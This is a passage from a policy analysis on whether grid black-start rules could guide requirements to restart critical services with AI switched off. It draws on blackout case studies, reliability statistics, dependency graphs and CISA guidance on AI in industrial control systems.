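A count of failed units alone doesn't answer this argument, because a plan with three units can survive the loss of two. But the nine companies were volunteers, and the study team had looked for ones with relevant experience and a reputation for competence. The companies also answered before Uri and Elliott, so their answers can't explain what happened in those storms. Seven years after the study, NERC's larger survey found that only a limited number of companies had criteria requiring multiple gas connections.

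Having more black-start units helps less if they share a gas pipeline. In Texas, many black-start units are close to the next-start units they are supposed to crank. This makes the cranking path short and easy to test, but one break in the gas supply could stop both generators. A spare is therefore less useful the more likely it is to fail for the same reason as the unit it replaces.

### How one shared cause defeats three backups

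Suppose a plan has three black-start units, and each starts 90 percent of the time. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.001, so at least one unit starts 99.9 percent of the time.

Now suppose there is also a 5 percent chance of an event that stops all three units, such as a loss of pressure in a pipeline they share. At least one unit starts only if this event doesn't occur and the units don't all fail for separate reasons. The chance of that is 0.95 × 0.999, or about 94.9 percent. The risk that no unit starts rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20.

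Adding more units on the same pipeline hardly helps. Even with ten units, the 5 percent risk they share limits the chance that at least one starts to 95 percent, however reliable each unit is. Reducing that shared risk to 1 percent raises the chance for three units to 98.9 percent. A company with three gas-fired units would therefore gain more from giving one of them an independent fuel supply than from adding a fourth on the same pipeline.

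The 5 percent is only an illustration, and real shared causes often affect only some of the units. Fuel problems during Uri, for example, affected 11 of the 28 units. Routine tests are a poor way to estimate the shared risk because companies usually test units one at a time and in ordinary conditions. Three gas-fired units could each have an excellent test record and still fail together if the gas supply stopped.

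An AI product used at every site would be another shared cause of failure. If all three plants used the same supplier's software to diagnose faults, and staff could not complete a start without it, a bad update or an outage at the supplier could keep all three from starting. Buying from three suppliers would reduce that risk, provided their products didn't all run on the same underlying model.

Different suppliers would not help if a government ordered the whole class of AI switched off, because none of the three units could then start. If staff could start one of them without AI, the chance of starting at least one unit would be 90 percent. If they could start all three without AI, it would be 99.9 percent, as long as the units shared no other weakness.

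### When the repair tools are down too

Computer systems can have circular dependencies like the one between gas and electricity. On 4 October 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were offline for about six hours. During routine maintenance, engineers at their owner, Meta, issued a command to measure the capacity of the network linking its data centres. The command disconnected the data centres instead, and a bug in a checking tool let it through. Meta's name servers, which translate addresses such as facebook.com into numbers for computers, then withdrew from the internet automatically because they could no longer reach the data centres.

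Meta's engineers could not fix the fault in the usual way because their remote access and many of their internal tools depended on the network that had failed. The company had to send people to the data centres, where security measures made the buildings hard to enter and the equipment hard to alter, even in person. The people on site eventually fixed the fault.

Restarting the services posed a problem familiar to grid operators, because power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts and a sudden return of all the traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Engineers therefore restored the load gradually. Meta had practised for major failures and credited those drills with helping the recovery, but it had never simulated the loss of its entire internal network.

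On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike was the common cause of crashes on about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the machines were stuck in a loop, crashing again before they could download the correction. Staff had to start these computers in a repair mode, one at a time, and delete a file.

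Repairing a computer with an encrypted disk often required a recovery key. Some organizations stored their keys on Windows servers that had also crashed, so they had to repair those servers before they could read the keys for other computers. A server with an encrypted disk might need its own key. Keeping a copy of the keys on paper, or on a system that the update could not reach, avoided the problem.

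Neither failure involved AI, but the same kind of loop could arise in a control room if staff needed an AI system to diagnose a network fault and could reach that system only through the faulty network.

### Finding an order for the restart

Engineers can look for such loops in advance by drawing a dependency graph. Each system is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every system that cannot start without it. The table describes a simplified graph for a hypothetical country whose grid operators have come to rely on AI for dispatch (deciding which power stations run and how much they produce).

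| System | What it needs in order to start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Gas, telecoms, AI-run dispatch | Gas fuels the plants, operators send instructions over the network, and AI chooses which plants run |
| Gas | Power | Processing plants and some compressors use electricity |
| Telecoms | Power, data centres | Phone masts use electricity, and the network's control software runs in data centres |
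| Data centres | Power, telecoms | Servers use electricity, and staff manage them over the network |
| AI-run dispatch | Data centres | The models run there |

If all five systems are down, none can start, because each needs at least one of the others. A restart becomes possible if some systems can start alone, for instance with stored fuel, batteries or manual procedures. A restart order exists only if every loop in the dependency graph contains at least one of these self-starting systems.

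In a dependency loop with no self-starting system, each system waits for the one before it, so none can go first. If every loop contains a self-starting system, engineers can erase the arrows that lead into those systems in the dependency graph, since those systems don't have to wait. This breaks every loop. A finite graph without loops always has at least one system that isn't waiting for another. Operators can start that system, cross it off, and repeat until everything is running.

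In the example, power and gas form one loop, and telecoms and data centres form another. The two loops share no systems, so at least two systems must be self-starting. Power and telecoms are enough, because every loop in the graph passes through one or the other. They start from their own reserves, gas and data centres follow, and AI-run dispatch comes last. The only other pair that would work is power and data centres.

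Mathematicians call the smallest such group a minimum feedback vertex set. Finding it is easy with five systems, but no known method is guaranteed to do so efficiently for every large graph. Checking a proposed group is much easier, because a computer can erase the arrows into the chosen systems and quickly search for any remaining loop. A regulator could therefore ask companies to propose their self-starting systems and check the proposal, without having to find the smallest group itself.

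The check can only find loops that are in the graph. The table groups thousands of pieces of equipment under "power", so it would not show a loop between a particular substation and a particular compressor. The graph also ignores quantities, so a restart could pass the check even if the first generator is too small to start the second. Listing alternative fuels can also hide a dependency, as with the Texas unit that can burn gas or oil but needs gas to start.

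After Winter Storm Uri, Texas mapped its critical gas and electricity facilities, and a 2023 law allowed companies in both industries to request access to the relevant parts of the map. FERC and NERC found it unclear how companies would use the map to produce a joint restoration plan. Gas companies were also reluctant to share operating data, partly because they compete with each other. A map that included telecoms, data centres and AI suppliers would need even more competitors to cooperate.

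### Reserves that run out

A self-starting system usually has a time limit. Companies in NERC's survey reported that the batteries that run substation controls last between 4 and 70 hours, and most are meant to last eight. During the Iberian blackout, eight-hour batteries would have run out at about 8:30 in the evening at any substation that still had no other supply. Some companies have portable generators or battery trailers to back up these batteries, and one said its reliability coordinator requires backup generation at every substation on the restoration path.

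A restart order therefore has to include deadlines as well as a sequence. If telecoms can run for eight hours without the grid, power has to reach them within eight hours. If a black-start unit has fuel for 12 hours, the gas system has to be working again by then, or trucks have to deliver more fuel. If a deadline is missed, a system that was running shuts down, and the systems that depend on it may fail too.

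The AI-off state is harder than an ordinary restart, in which operators might manage dispatch by hand for one night and return to the AI in the morning. If the AI must stay off, they have to continue by hand for as long as the order lasts. Anything that cannot work without AI also stays off, along with everything that depends on it.

The choice of self-starting systems can also change. If the authorities closed the data centres along with the AI, power and data centres would no longer be a workable pair. Power and telecoms could still start, but the telecoms network would have to run indefinitely without the control software in those data centres, so an emergency mode that lasted eight hours would only delay its failure.

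## What tests and real blackouts show about readiness

A company may claim that a black-start unit can run for 72 hours without new fuel, or that a telephone network can run for eight hours without the grid. It can support the claim with a document, a simulation, a test of one unit, or a live restoration, in which engineers switch off part of the grid and bring it back. EOP-005-3 requires documents and unit tests, but accepts a simulation for the plan as a whole. Most disagreement about readiness is about what a simulation or a unit test can miss.

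### Four kinds of proof

A written restoration plan is the easiest evidence of readiness to get. An auditor can check that it names a unit, a cranking path and a load, and that the equipment exists. This shows that somebody has thought the restart through, but not that any of the equipment works.

A simulation checks whether the plan is physically possible, for instance whether the black-start unit can hold the voltage while the next plant's largest motor starts. The reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of the model. In a 2018 review of nine companies, FERC and NERC staff found that the models differed widely. Some companies simulated the protective relays along the path to the next plant. One left them out because it intended to disable all its transmission protection during a black start. Some measured the current that each motor at the next plant draws, while others used a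 formula. Most included the transformer at the black-start unit but left out the other large transformers on the path.

Energizing a transformer can stop a restart because the transformer may briefly draw several times its full-load current, a surge called inrush current. Engineers can't predict the size of the surge exactly, since it depends partly on how much magnetism remains in the iron core from the transformer's last use. A large grid supplies the surge easily, but a small generator running alone may trip.

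A unit test uses the real machine, so it tests the starting system, the controls and the crew's knowledge. If the company chooses to affirm that the unit could energize a bus rather than demonstrate it, the crew has seen the machine run but not supply anything outside the plant. Even the full test leaves out the transformers, the line and the next plant's pumps.

A live restoration tests whatever part of that chain the engineers include, the order of switching, and the conversations between control rooms. It can also uncover faults that nobody thought to model. It is expensive and somewhat dangerous, so companies do it rarely.

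### What a run of passes is worth

Suppose a unit has passed all n of its tests. If its chance of failing is p each time, and one test doesn't affect the next, the chance of that record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often reject any value of p that would give the observed result less than a 5 percent chance. The highest value they don't reject is called the 95 percent upper bound, which here equals 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

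| Tests passed, with no failures | Upper bound on the chance of failure | Years needed at one test every three years | Years needed at one test a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 26% | 30 | 10 |
| 20 | 14% | 60 | 20 |
| 59 | just under 5% | 177 | 59 |

A unit could therefore pass every test for nine years at the minimum rate and still be one that fails more often than it works. The bound reflects only the test results and doesn't show that such a unit is likely. Engineers also have maintenance records and experience with similar machines, which usually justify more confidence than three tests do. A single failure weakens the evidence considerably. With one failure in ten tests, the bound is 39 percent, and a company would need 93 tests with only one failure to bring it below 5 percent.

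A company can reach 59 passes sooner by pooling results across units. If 20 units each pass three tests, the company has 60 passes, and the upper bound on the average unit's chance of failure falls to just under 5 percent. This helps a planner estimate how many units in a fleet are likely to start. It helps much less if the restart depends on one particular unit, because that unit may be much less reliable than the average. A unit that fails half the time has a one-in-eight chance of passing three tests.

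Pooling also requires the results to be independent. Twenty tests in the same mild week, on gas from the same pipeline, provide less information than 20 spread over several winters. All these calculations assume that the unit faces the same task in a test as in a blackout, which was not true in South Australia in 2016.

### South Australia, 28 September 2016

South Australia lost its entire grid at 16:18 on 28 September 2016, cutting off about 850,000 customers. Tornadoes had damaged three transmission lines, nine wind farms had reduced output after repeated voltage dips, and the main link to neighbouring Victoria had tripped under the extra flow. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) had contracted two power stations for black-start service. Both services failed, for reasons that AEMO's *Black System South Australia 28 September 2016* (2017) explains.

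At Quarantine Power Station, a small generator was meant to start a larger one, which could then energize the high-voltage network and supply other power stations. AEMO called for the restart at 16:37, and the small generator started. But when ElectraNet, the transmission company, connected the two machines, a circuit breaker tripped. Three attempts to close it used up the energy stored in its mechanism, and the breaker could not operate again until a crew reset it the next morning.

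Quarantine had passed its tests, but with a different switching order. In the tests, ElectraNet closed the breakers between the two generators before starting the small one, so the voltage on the larger generator's transformers rose gradually. During the blackout, it brought the small generator up to full voltage before closing the last breaker. The transformers drew a large inrush current, which caused the trip.

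ElectraNet had written separate procedures for tests and for real blackouts. Both had to protect a customer's equipment from abnormal voltages. In a test, staff did this by opening an isolator, a switch that they can operate only when there is no voltage on either side. They could not do this in a real restart. AEMO had copies of both procedures, but the people who ran the tests, at AEMO and at the station's owner, Origin Energy, did not know that the procedures differed. Further tests of the same kind would not have exposed the fault. Even 59 passes would have bounded only the failure rate of the test procedure, which ElectraNet did not intend to use in a blackout.

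At Mintaro, the other contracted station, a diesel generator had to power the main unit's pumps and controls. It started automatically but broke down within seconds, probably because of a lightning strike. AEMO concluded that the failure did not delay the restart. Mintaro could not have restarted the large power stations alone, and most of the smaller plants it might have worked with were also unavailable.

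A successful start, even a very recent one, is weak evidence that a generator will still be running six hours later. Port Lincoln's three local generators passed test runs the day before the storm. All three started after the blackout, and the town had power again by 19:15. Shortly before one in the morning, extreme weather tripped two of them, the third could not keep the frequency steady, and the town lost power again. The third ran again, imperfectly, on 30 September, and the other two became available on 8 October.

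Power from Victoria restarted the state. AEMO and ElectraNet had begun preparing that route alongside the one from Quarantine, and power reached the main power stations through it at 18:28. AEMO estimates that a working service at Quarantine would have let those stations begin restarting about an hour earlier. Origin offered to combine several of its small generators, but AEMO declined because nobody had tested the method and the risks were unknown. Testing can therefore also give operators more alternatives they are willing to try when the plan fails.

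The first customers had power by 19:00. By midnight, AEMO had restored 80 to 90 percent of the load that could be restored, which excluded places beyond the damaged lines. This was about 64 percent of demand at the same time the day before. The last load returned on 11 October. AEMO compared its midnight result with other blackouts and found it typical. Turkey restored 80 percent of its load in six and a half hours in 2015, and Hawaii took 15 hours to restore the same share in 2008.

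The national energy regulator, AER, found breaches of the rules before the blackout and during the electricity market suspension that followed. It found no specific breach by AEMO or the companies in the restoration itself, even though neither restart service had worked.

AEMO was already testing each restart service once a year, three times as often as EOP-005-3 requires, so it focused on what the tests covered. It committed to identifying and explaining any difference between a test and the real restart procedure, and to having small starting generators like Mintaro's diesel tested separately as well. A month after the blackout, Quarantine passed a test with the gradual method, which ElectraNet had agreed to use in real restarts for the time being.

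### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Portugal's two black-start plants also failed at first and took hours to start. Power Peak Digest reports that some lines tripped repeatedly as operators tried to restore them. Portugal still rebuilt its transmission grid in just under 12 hours, and Spain in about 15.5, but homes can remain without power after the high-voltage network is rebuilt. Carbon Brief reports that almost all supplies in the two countries were back by the following morning.

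Power Peak Digest's summary of the official factual report mentions the failed attempts without giving a cause, so it is hard to say whether better tests would have prevented them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing on the final report, says the report's recommendations on restoration cover black-start capability, testing, communication and reconnection. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the report calls for mandatory black-start tests every three years, or after significant changes to a plant's voltage regulators or protection systems.

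European rules already required tests every three years, so the important addition is a test after equipment changes, because an earlier pass is poor evidence about equipment that engineers have since altered. South Australia's experience suggests that procedures should also be tested when they change. ElectraNet had sent AEMO its detailed blackout procedures in March 2016 and updated them in August. A test of the new switching order then would probably have tripped the breaker during working hours, with a crew nearby.

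In the two blackouts, Quarantine, Mintaro and the two Portuguese plants all failed at their first attempt to start. These four cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because that would leave out several Spanish hydroelectric plants that made successful black starts on the same day as the Portuguese failures. But the four failures do show that a plant with a contract and a good test record may still fail at its first attempt.

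Operators nevertheless restored both grids within a day, except where storm damage prevented it. They had more than one way to restart and could draw power from neighbouring grids that were still running, so neither blackout is good evidence of how a restart would go if the neighbouring grids were down too.

### What longer tests taught utilities

Some American utilities test more than EOP-005-3 requires. Among the companies in the 2018 review, some required a black-start unit to be ready to serve load within three hours, or to run alone with steady voltage and frequency for 10 to 30 minutes. Others had the unit energize the whole cranking path to the next plant. FERC and NERC staff called this "expanded testing", and every company that had done it reported learning something valuable.

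One company found in its first expanded test that its black-start unit could not energize a large transformer on the cranking path. The standard test ends before that transformer, so the unit could have kept passing it. Engineers solved the problem by lowering the generator's voltage from 13.8 kilovolts to about 4 before connecting the path, which kept the inrush current within what the generator could supply. After a few minutes, they raised the voltage to normal. A similar gradual method had worked in the tests at Quarantine.

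Even that company's tests stopped one breaker short of the next power station. The station's owner would not let the company start the pumps and fans, because a failed attempt might damage them and nobody had agreed to pay for the damage. The company also had only two hours a year for the test and had to stay within environmental limits. An older study in the review's reading list shows that a complete test is possible. Engineers used a small, distant hydroelectric plant to restart a large coal-fired station, compared the results with their simulation, and found that the method needed only minor changes to equipment and procedures.

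Live tests need many people. Utilities send staff to substations and along the lines to watch for sagging wires or abnormal voltages, and add control room operators so that the regular shift can look after the rest of the grid. They usually choose a path they can isolate without cutting off customers, or wait until part of it is out of service for maintenance. This may be impossible where the path runs through a city or an industrial area, so the tested paths are likely to be the easier ones.

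The review cited South Australia as a reason to study the subject, but it recommended expanded tests only where feasible and proposed no new duty. Its staff concluded that the costs of a mandatory test currently outweighed the benefits, especially for companies that would have to black out customers. They also worried that owners would withdraw their generators from black-start service, leaving fewer units to restart the grid. This second concern depends on the service being voluntary, so it would matter less for a hospital or a water company, which could not opt out of a duty to restart without AI.

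### Other fuels, cold weather and surprise

A crew also learns little from a test about conditions it avoided. In its 2025 study, NERC recommended that planners consider regular start-up tests on backup fuel for units designed to start on it, and timed tests of switching between fuels. The time matters because a unit that stops or loses output during the switch could bring down the small island it is supporting.

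After the failures in winter storms Uri and Elliott, NERC wanted companies to run some of the start-up tests in extreme cold. Where that isn't practical, it accepts a tabletop exercise, where staff talk through the procedure. This can reveal a missing step but not an equipment fault such as a frozen valve. The study also found no clear criteria for how long a black-start unit can stand idle below freezing before it needs extra protection. A plant's heaters may depend on the grid, so a winter test that begins while the heaters are still warm can be easier than a start several hours into a blackout.

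Another weakness of scheduled tests is that staff can prepare for them. Suppose a starting battery is flat one week in ten, and the crew always checks it before a test. Every scheduled test will succeed, but the unit will fail in about one blackout in ten. Unannounced tests would also fail about one time in ten.

The federal inquiry into Winter Storm Elliott asked for a study of whether unscheduled or unannounced tests, such as those used by the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, would improve reliability in extreme cold. NERC's study quotes the request, but none of its nine recommendations addresses it. One reasonable objection is that a surprise test can interrupt maintenance, use up the limited running hours allowed by an environmental permit, or happen when too few people are on site to run the machine safely. A regulator could reduce these problems by announcing that a test will happen sometime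 in January and then giving a few hours' warning. A few hours is too short to replace a worn part but long enough to charge a battery, so the warning has to be shorter than the time needed to fix the faults the test is supposed to detect.

Surprise tests work best for single units. Testing a whole cranking path requires the grid operator to plan outages, so at least some of the people involved will know about the test in advance.

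### Three meanings of "guarantee"

The claim that black-start rules could guarantee a restart without AI can mean three things. The weakest is that an approved plan exists. A stronger meaning is that someone has shown they can carry out the plan. The strongest is that the chance of success and the time needed have known limits, so a government could say, for example, that a region has at least a 95 percent chance of recovering most of its supply within a day.

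EOP-005-3 fully provides the weakest guarantee and partly provides the stronger one. It requires companies to show that individual units can start, but only under the fuel, weather and switching order of the test, and it accepts a simulation for the rest of the restart. It doesn't provide the strongest guarantee, because it sets neither a restoration time nor a probability of success.

Great Britain's restoration standard sets a time and a share of demand. Australia's standard specifies reliability as well as the time and level of restoration, according to the Australian Energy Market Commission (AEMC) Reliability Panel's *System Restart Standard* (2025), a draft of the current revision. The final version takes effect in July 2027, and the AEMC expects it to support the purchase of additional services to make the overall restart more reliable.

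These figures are targets that a grid operator uses to decide how much restart capacity to buy. The operator still needs evidence that it will meet them. AEMO would need 29 consecutive passes to establish from tests alone, with 95 percent confidence, that a single service works at least 90 percent of the time. At one test a year, that would take almost three decades, and the owner would probably replace much of the equipment in that time. A reliability figure for a restart service therefore depends heavily on engineering judgement.

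Australian regulators are trying to improve the evidence. The AEMC Reliability Panel's *System Restart Review* (2025) reports that companies and other interested parties told the panel the rules on testing restart services and on local restart procedures could be stronger. The panel's *Rule Change Request to enhance system restart frameworks* (April 2026) formally proposed rule changes to strengthen how the industry validates its restoration plans.

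The argument's first premise, that black-start duties give power companies a real ability to restart a grid, therefore holds in a moderate form. Companies with these duties have plans, trained staff and machines that usually start in tests, and grids do come back after blackouts. It is less certain how much the duties contribute to these recoveries, because neighbouring grids supplied much of the power in South Australia and Spain. A duty to restart services without AI would have the same limits if it were copied from EOP-005-3. Compliance could show that parts of a service work without AI, but it could not quantify the chance that the whole service would.

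### Testing a service with its AI off

For an AI-off restart, the document would list each AI system a service uses, the manual procedure that replaces it, and the people who can carry out that procedure. An auditor could compare the list with the company's software contracts and network records. A company could pass this check even if nobody had ever tried the procedures.

In a simulation, staff would run a copy of the service with the AI removed. Grid operators might have to choose by hand which power stations to run, using the demand recorded on last winter's busiest day. Staff could make mistakes without hurting anyone, and trainers could add a broken power line or a missing colleague. But the engineers who build the copy can remove only the AI systems they know about. If a supplier's scheduling tool uses a language model without the company's knowledge, the simulated tool will probably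 keep working when the real one would stop.

The equivalent of a unit test would cover one control room, one hospital laboratory or one bank's payments desk. Staff would shut the system down, disconnect the AI, start again and work a full shift. A system left running may still hold forecasts or settings that the AI produced an hour earlier, so a test without the shutdown would show only that people can continue for a while on the AI's last instructions. Working a full shift would catch failures like the one at Port Lincoln, which appeared hours after a successful start.

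If lawmakers copied the option to affirm, a bank could restart its payments desk without AI, process no payments, and state that it could. The test would then leave out payment processing, where hidden dependencies are most likely to appear.

A live restoration would switch off the stated class of AI across a whole service or region, including its suppliers, and restart operations under real demand. Of these tests, only this one would show whether the hospital, its laboratory and its drug wholesaler can all manage by hand on the same day. It would also show whether they are counting on the same few experienced people.

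In a test of any scale, staff would have to use the procedure they would use in an emergency. A water company would repeat ElectraNet's mistake if it printed out the week's AI forecast before its test began, because a sudden shutdown would leave no time to print it.

Operations that rely on AI should be easier to test frequently than power stations. A payments desk that works one shift a month without AI could reach 59 tests in just under five years, while a black-start unit tested at the minimum rate would need 177 years. But software changes much faster than a gas turbine. If an update in the third year gives the AI a task that a simple program used to do, the earlier passes are weak evidence that the new system would pass. The European recommendation to test again after significant changes would be especially useful for this reason, though a company that updates its software every week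 would need to decide which changes are significant.

Tests on a live service can cause harm. Meta's six-hour outage in 2021 began when engineers issued a command during routine maintenance. If each live AI-off test had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a serious failure, the chance of at least one in 59 tests would be about 5.7 percent. Whether the tests are worth that risk depends on how likely a real shutdown is and how much they improve the response to it, and nobody has good figures for either.

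Companies can lower the risk of a test, but usually by making it less realistic. They can choose a quiet night, when there is less work to do by hand. They can start with one district, whose neighbours still have their AI and can help. They can also keep the AI running in the background, ready to take over if waiting times or error rates pass an agreed limit. But then the test does not show whether some forgotten component still depends on the AI. A sensible programme might begin with all these protections and remove them one at a time as results improve, much as utilities first energize a path at low voltage.

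How far a test should go depends on whether staff can correct their mistakes. A bank could run live tests under fairly heavy demand because it can usually reverse a wrong payment the next day. Since a hospital cannot reverse a wrong dose, it could practise on simulated patients and run its laboratory by hand on duplicate samples while the normal system handles the real ones. It would have good reason to stop well short of switching off everything at once.

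## What "all AI switched off" would mean

A blackout is easy to recognize because meters across the region read zero, but no instrument shows that AI is absent. A water company could cancel its chatbot subscriptions, stop buying forecasts and still have a small trained model running inside a pump controller.

The argument's second premise is that regulators can define the AI-off state and check that a service has reached it. How hard this is depends mostly on which class of AI the law specifies.

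### What counts as AI

In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), other American agencies and agencies in six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The document distinguishes several kinds of software that predict or decide things.

In fixed-rule automation, an engineer writes every rule, for instance that a pump stops when a tank is full. In a statistical model, a person chooses the general form of a formula, such as a straight line relating electricity demand to temperature, and fits its numbers to past data. A machine learning system learns relationships from data without anyone programming them explicitly, and these can be very complicated. Large language models are machine learning systems that respond to ordinary language, usually with some randomness, so the same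 question can produce different answers. AI agents use such models to make decisions and act on their own.

CISA counts all of these as AI. It uses the definition in US law, which covers systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". CISA's examples include ladder logic (the traditional way to program industrial controllers) and some safety instrumented systems, which shut a plant down when it becomes dangerous. If an order to switch off all AI used this definition, a power station would have to run without part of its emergency protection. CISA's advice concentrates on machine learning, language models and agents because they raise more complex safety and security problems.

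Even the line between statistics and machine learning is unclear. CISA lists regression analysis as a statistical technique. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists linear regression, which fits a straight line through data, first among machine learning techniques. An AI-off order that banned machine learning could therefore allow a demand forecast at one company and forbid the same forecast at another. A law would have to name the techniques it covers to settle such cases.

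### Where AI sits in a control system

Engineers often describe a control system with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the machinery up to the head office. CISA gives examples of established and potential AI uses at each level.

| Level | Equipment | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, and devices that move valves or machinery | The devices supply data for training models |
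| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models detect anomalies, balance loads or keep equipment in a known safe state |
| 2 | SCADA and operators' screens | Models look for early signs of equipment faults |
| 3 | Supervision of a whole site, and data archives | Models predict maintenance needs and make recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Office and business networks | Language models and agents help with office work, and other models analyse plant and office data together |

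According to CISA, language models typically run at levels 4 and 5, and simpler predictive models at the levels below. This is encouraging for a restart, because the first steps of a black start mostly involve generators, breakers, local controllers and SCADA, while the large models that a shutdown order would probably target are mostly on office networks.

The separation may not last. CISA expects suppliers to sell increasingly sophisticated devices that use AI to modify how equipment is controlled. Some devices already have built-in AI that may need an internet connection to work. A company that replaces a worn-out controller with a newer model could therefore make level 1 depend on a distant data centre.

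### What grid operators use AI for

The Texas grid operator, ERCOT, has described its own use of AI in unusual detail. By August 2025 it had two machine learning tools in service. One forecasts how much energy is stored in the state's batteries, and the other forecasts the demand of large customers that can vary their consumption. Both forecast up to a week ahead and update every hour. They average the results of several models and add a neural network for some extreme weather. Staff use them to analyse problems in the electricity market, and neither tool switches equipment.

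ERCOT was also developing a tool to find the faulty data behind strange market prices. The existing system used fixed rules, and some errors could go undetected for more than six months.

Other uses were only possibilities. ERCOT thought language models could advise operators during emergencies, for example on when to cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. It said adoption was slow partly because it is hard to explain how models produce their results. Security standards also limited its use of cloud computing, which many machine learning projects rely on.

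Two other sources describe a similar situation. Kroposki (2025), in *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, treats generative AI as a future control-room technology but notes that energy systems have used older kinds of AI for decades. Dalrymple (2025), in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts*, describes control rooms where people make the decisions, supported by automation that follows pre-programmed rules. AI has improved a lot since 2025, so some control rooms may now use more of it.

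There is weaker evidence that AI is entering restoration planning. ERCOT lists blackout restoration as a possible use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. But that list covers the power industry in general, and ERCOT leaves restoration out of the table of its own potential applications. ERCOT does suggest that language models could predict when power will return after an outage and help decide which repairs come first.

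Blackouts are so rare that a restoration model would have to learn almost entirely from simulations, and it would learn their errors too. If a simulation left out a transformer's inrush current, the model could recommend a switching order that trips a real generator.

An AI system that only helps write a restoration plan is less of a problem for an AI-off restart, because the finished plan can be printed. Its absence would matter if the plan failed and nobody in the control room knew why the model had put the steps in that order.

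AI can also become necessary without controlling anything. Dalrymple writes that operators keep extra power plants running partly because they don't know exactly how close the grid is to a blackout. He argues that AI could monitor the grid more closely and reduce wasted renewable energy, provided that developers can prove mathematically that it stays within safe limits. If operators came to trust it, they could run fewer extra plants. Running the grid without AI would then require wider safety margins again, and the plants that used to provide them might have closed.

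### Four hard cases

A gas turbine's controller might contain a small model that the manufacturer trained years ago and that never changes. Staff can switch the model off if the manufacturer provided a setting for this. If not, they would have to install older software or replace the controller, and either could break a working machine. Closing the data centres would not affect the model unless it needed an internet connection.

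The model could still affect a restart. CISA warns that models may become less accurate when they receive data unlike their training data, and a black start produces voltages and frequencies that are rare in normal operation. If the model classified these as a fault, it could stop the turbine. The company therefore needs a way to bypass the model, and should try the bypass during a black-start test.

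A grid operator that buys a demand forecast from a supplier receives a column of numbers and cannot tell from them whether a neural network or an analyst with a spreadsheet produced the forecast. The operator can stop using the forecast immediately, but has to ask the supplier how it works.

Losing the AI demand forecast would hardly matter in the first hours of a restart, because operators decide how much demand to connect, and a forecast based on ordinary days would miss the surge when customers are reconnected. By the second or third day, operators need a forecast to decide which power plants to run the next day. They could use demand from a recent day with similar weather and keep more plants in reserve to allow for a larger error.

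Software that AI wrote keeps working when the AI is switched off. For example, a program that displays alarms in a control room runs without the model that wrote it. Removing all such software would be close to impossible, because nothing in code reliably shows whether AI wrote it. AI authorship matters for a restart if a program fails, because programmers who have always asked an AI system to find faults may need days to understand code that none of them wrote. A separate problem is whether the code can be trusted at all if the AI that wrote it may have been hostile.

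A grid company could most easily overlook a repair contractor's reliance on a chatbot. The chatbot would stop working in a general shutdown, but it would not appear in a list of the company's own AI systems, and the company cannot switch it off for a test because it runs on the contractor's phone.

Yet this dependence on AI could delay a restart for hours. If the crew that reset the breaker at Quarantine Power Station had needed a chatbot to do it, the breaker might have stayed out of service even longer. Companies could keep printed manuals at each site and require contractors to do some repairs without AI every year.

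### A narrow definition and a broad one

A narrow definition of the AI-off state would cover only language models and agents, while a broad one would cover every model trained on data, including any in a turbine's controller. The narrow definition better fits the main reason for a shutdown order, which is fear of capable general-purpose systems. It would also be easier to check.

Suppose a utility has 40 software suppliers and 3,000 controllers. To check the narrow definition, staff might spend an eight-hour day on each supplier, reading the contract, asking what the product uses and looking at its network traffic, for a total of 320 hours. For the broad definition, they would also have to find out what runs inside each controller. At half an hour each, this adds 1,500 hours, nearly 19 times the 80 hours a year that FERC estimated for a generator operator's black-start testing duty.

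These numbers are only illustrative, and good records would reduce them. If the 3,000 controllers were of 60 types, with identical software within each type, the utility could examine just one controller of each type. At eight hours per type, the extra work would fall to 480 hours. But a software update can add an AI model to a controller that had none, so the utility would have to repeat part of the work after each update.

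The narrow definition leaves out some dependencies. For example, the supplier's demand forecast might come from a neural network in a data centre that closes along with the language models. The utility could pass its check under the narrow definition and still lose the forecast.

A definition between the two would cover language models and agents wherever they run, plus any other trained model that runs outside the company's control. Small fixed models on the company's own equipment could stay on, as long as the company listed them and could bypass any that might block a restart. To test for outside dependencies, inspectors could cut the site's data connections, except those listed in the restart plan, and have staff shut the service down and restart it. This would detect a controller that needs the internet even if nobody knew it contained AI.

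The test would not detect a language model on the company's own servers, so inspectors would still need to examine those. It also would not show what happens inside another company. If the plan relies on a fuel supplier, the supplier has to pass its own test.

The second premise therefore holds only if lawmakers drop the word "all". Regulators can define a limited class of AI and get good evidence that a service works without it. They can't realistically show that no trained model is running anywhere in a large utility, and a restart doesn't usually require that.

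### What CISA asks companies to do

CISA's advice already contains much of what a company would need for an AI-off restart. CISA advises companies to list their AI components and the other components that rely on them, and to give every process that uses AI a failsafe that returns it to traditional automation or manual control. It also advises them to set thresholds for switching, for example when a model's results are no longer accurate enough, and to explain in their emergency plans how to bypass or replace the AI.

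CISA also wants contracts to require explicit details of a product's AI features, and suppliers to disclose where the models run. Companies should ask whether the product can work on their own premises without a constant internet connection. The contract should state when AI features can be disabled and give the operator control over disabling them.

NSA (2025), summarizing the same advice, recommends sending data out of the control system to a separate AI system where appropriate. If data only flows outwards, the AI is also easier to remove, because staff can disconnect it without cutting a link that carries commands to equipment.

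CISA's guidance is voluntary and doesn't specify how long manual control has to last. A shutdown order could require weeks of it. The guidance's failsafes also deal mainly with the failure of a particular AI system, while an AI-off order would stop many at once. A control room with ten AI-assisted processes might have enough staff to run any one of them by hand, but not all ten at once.

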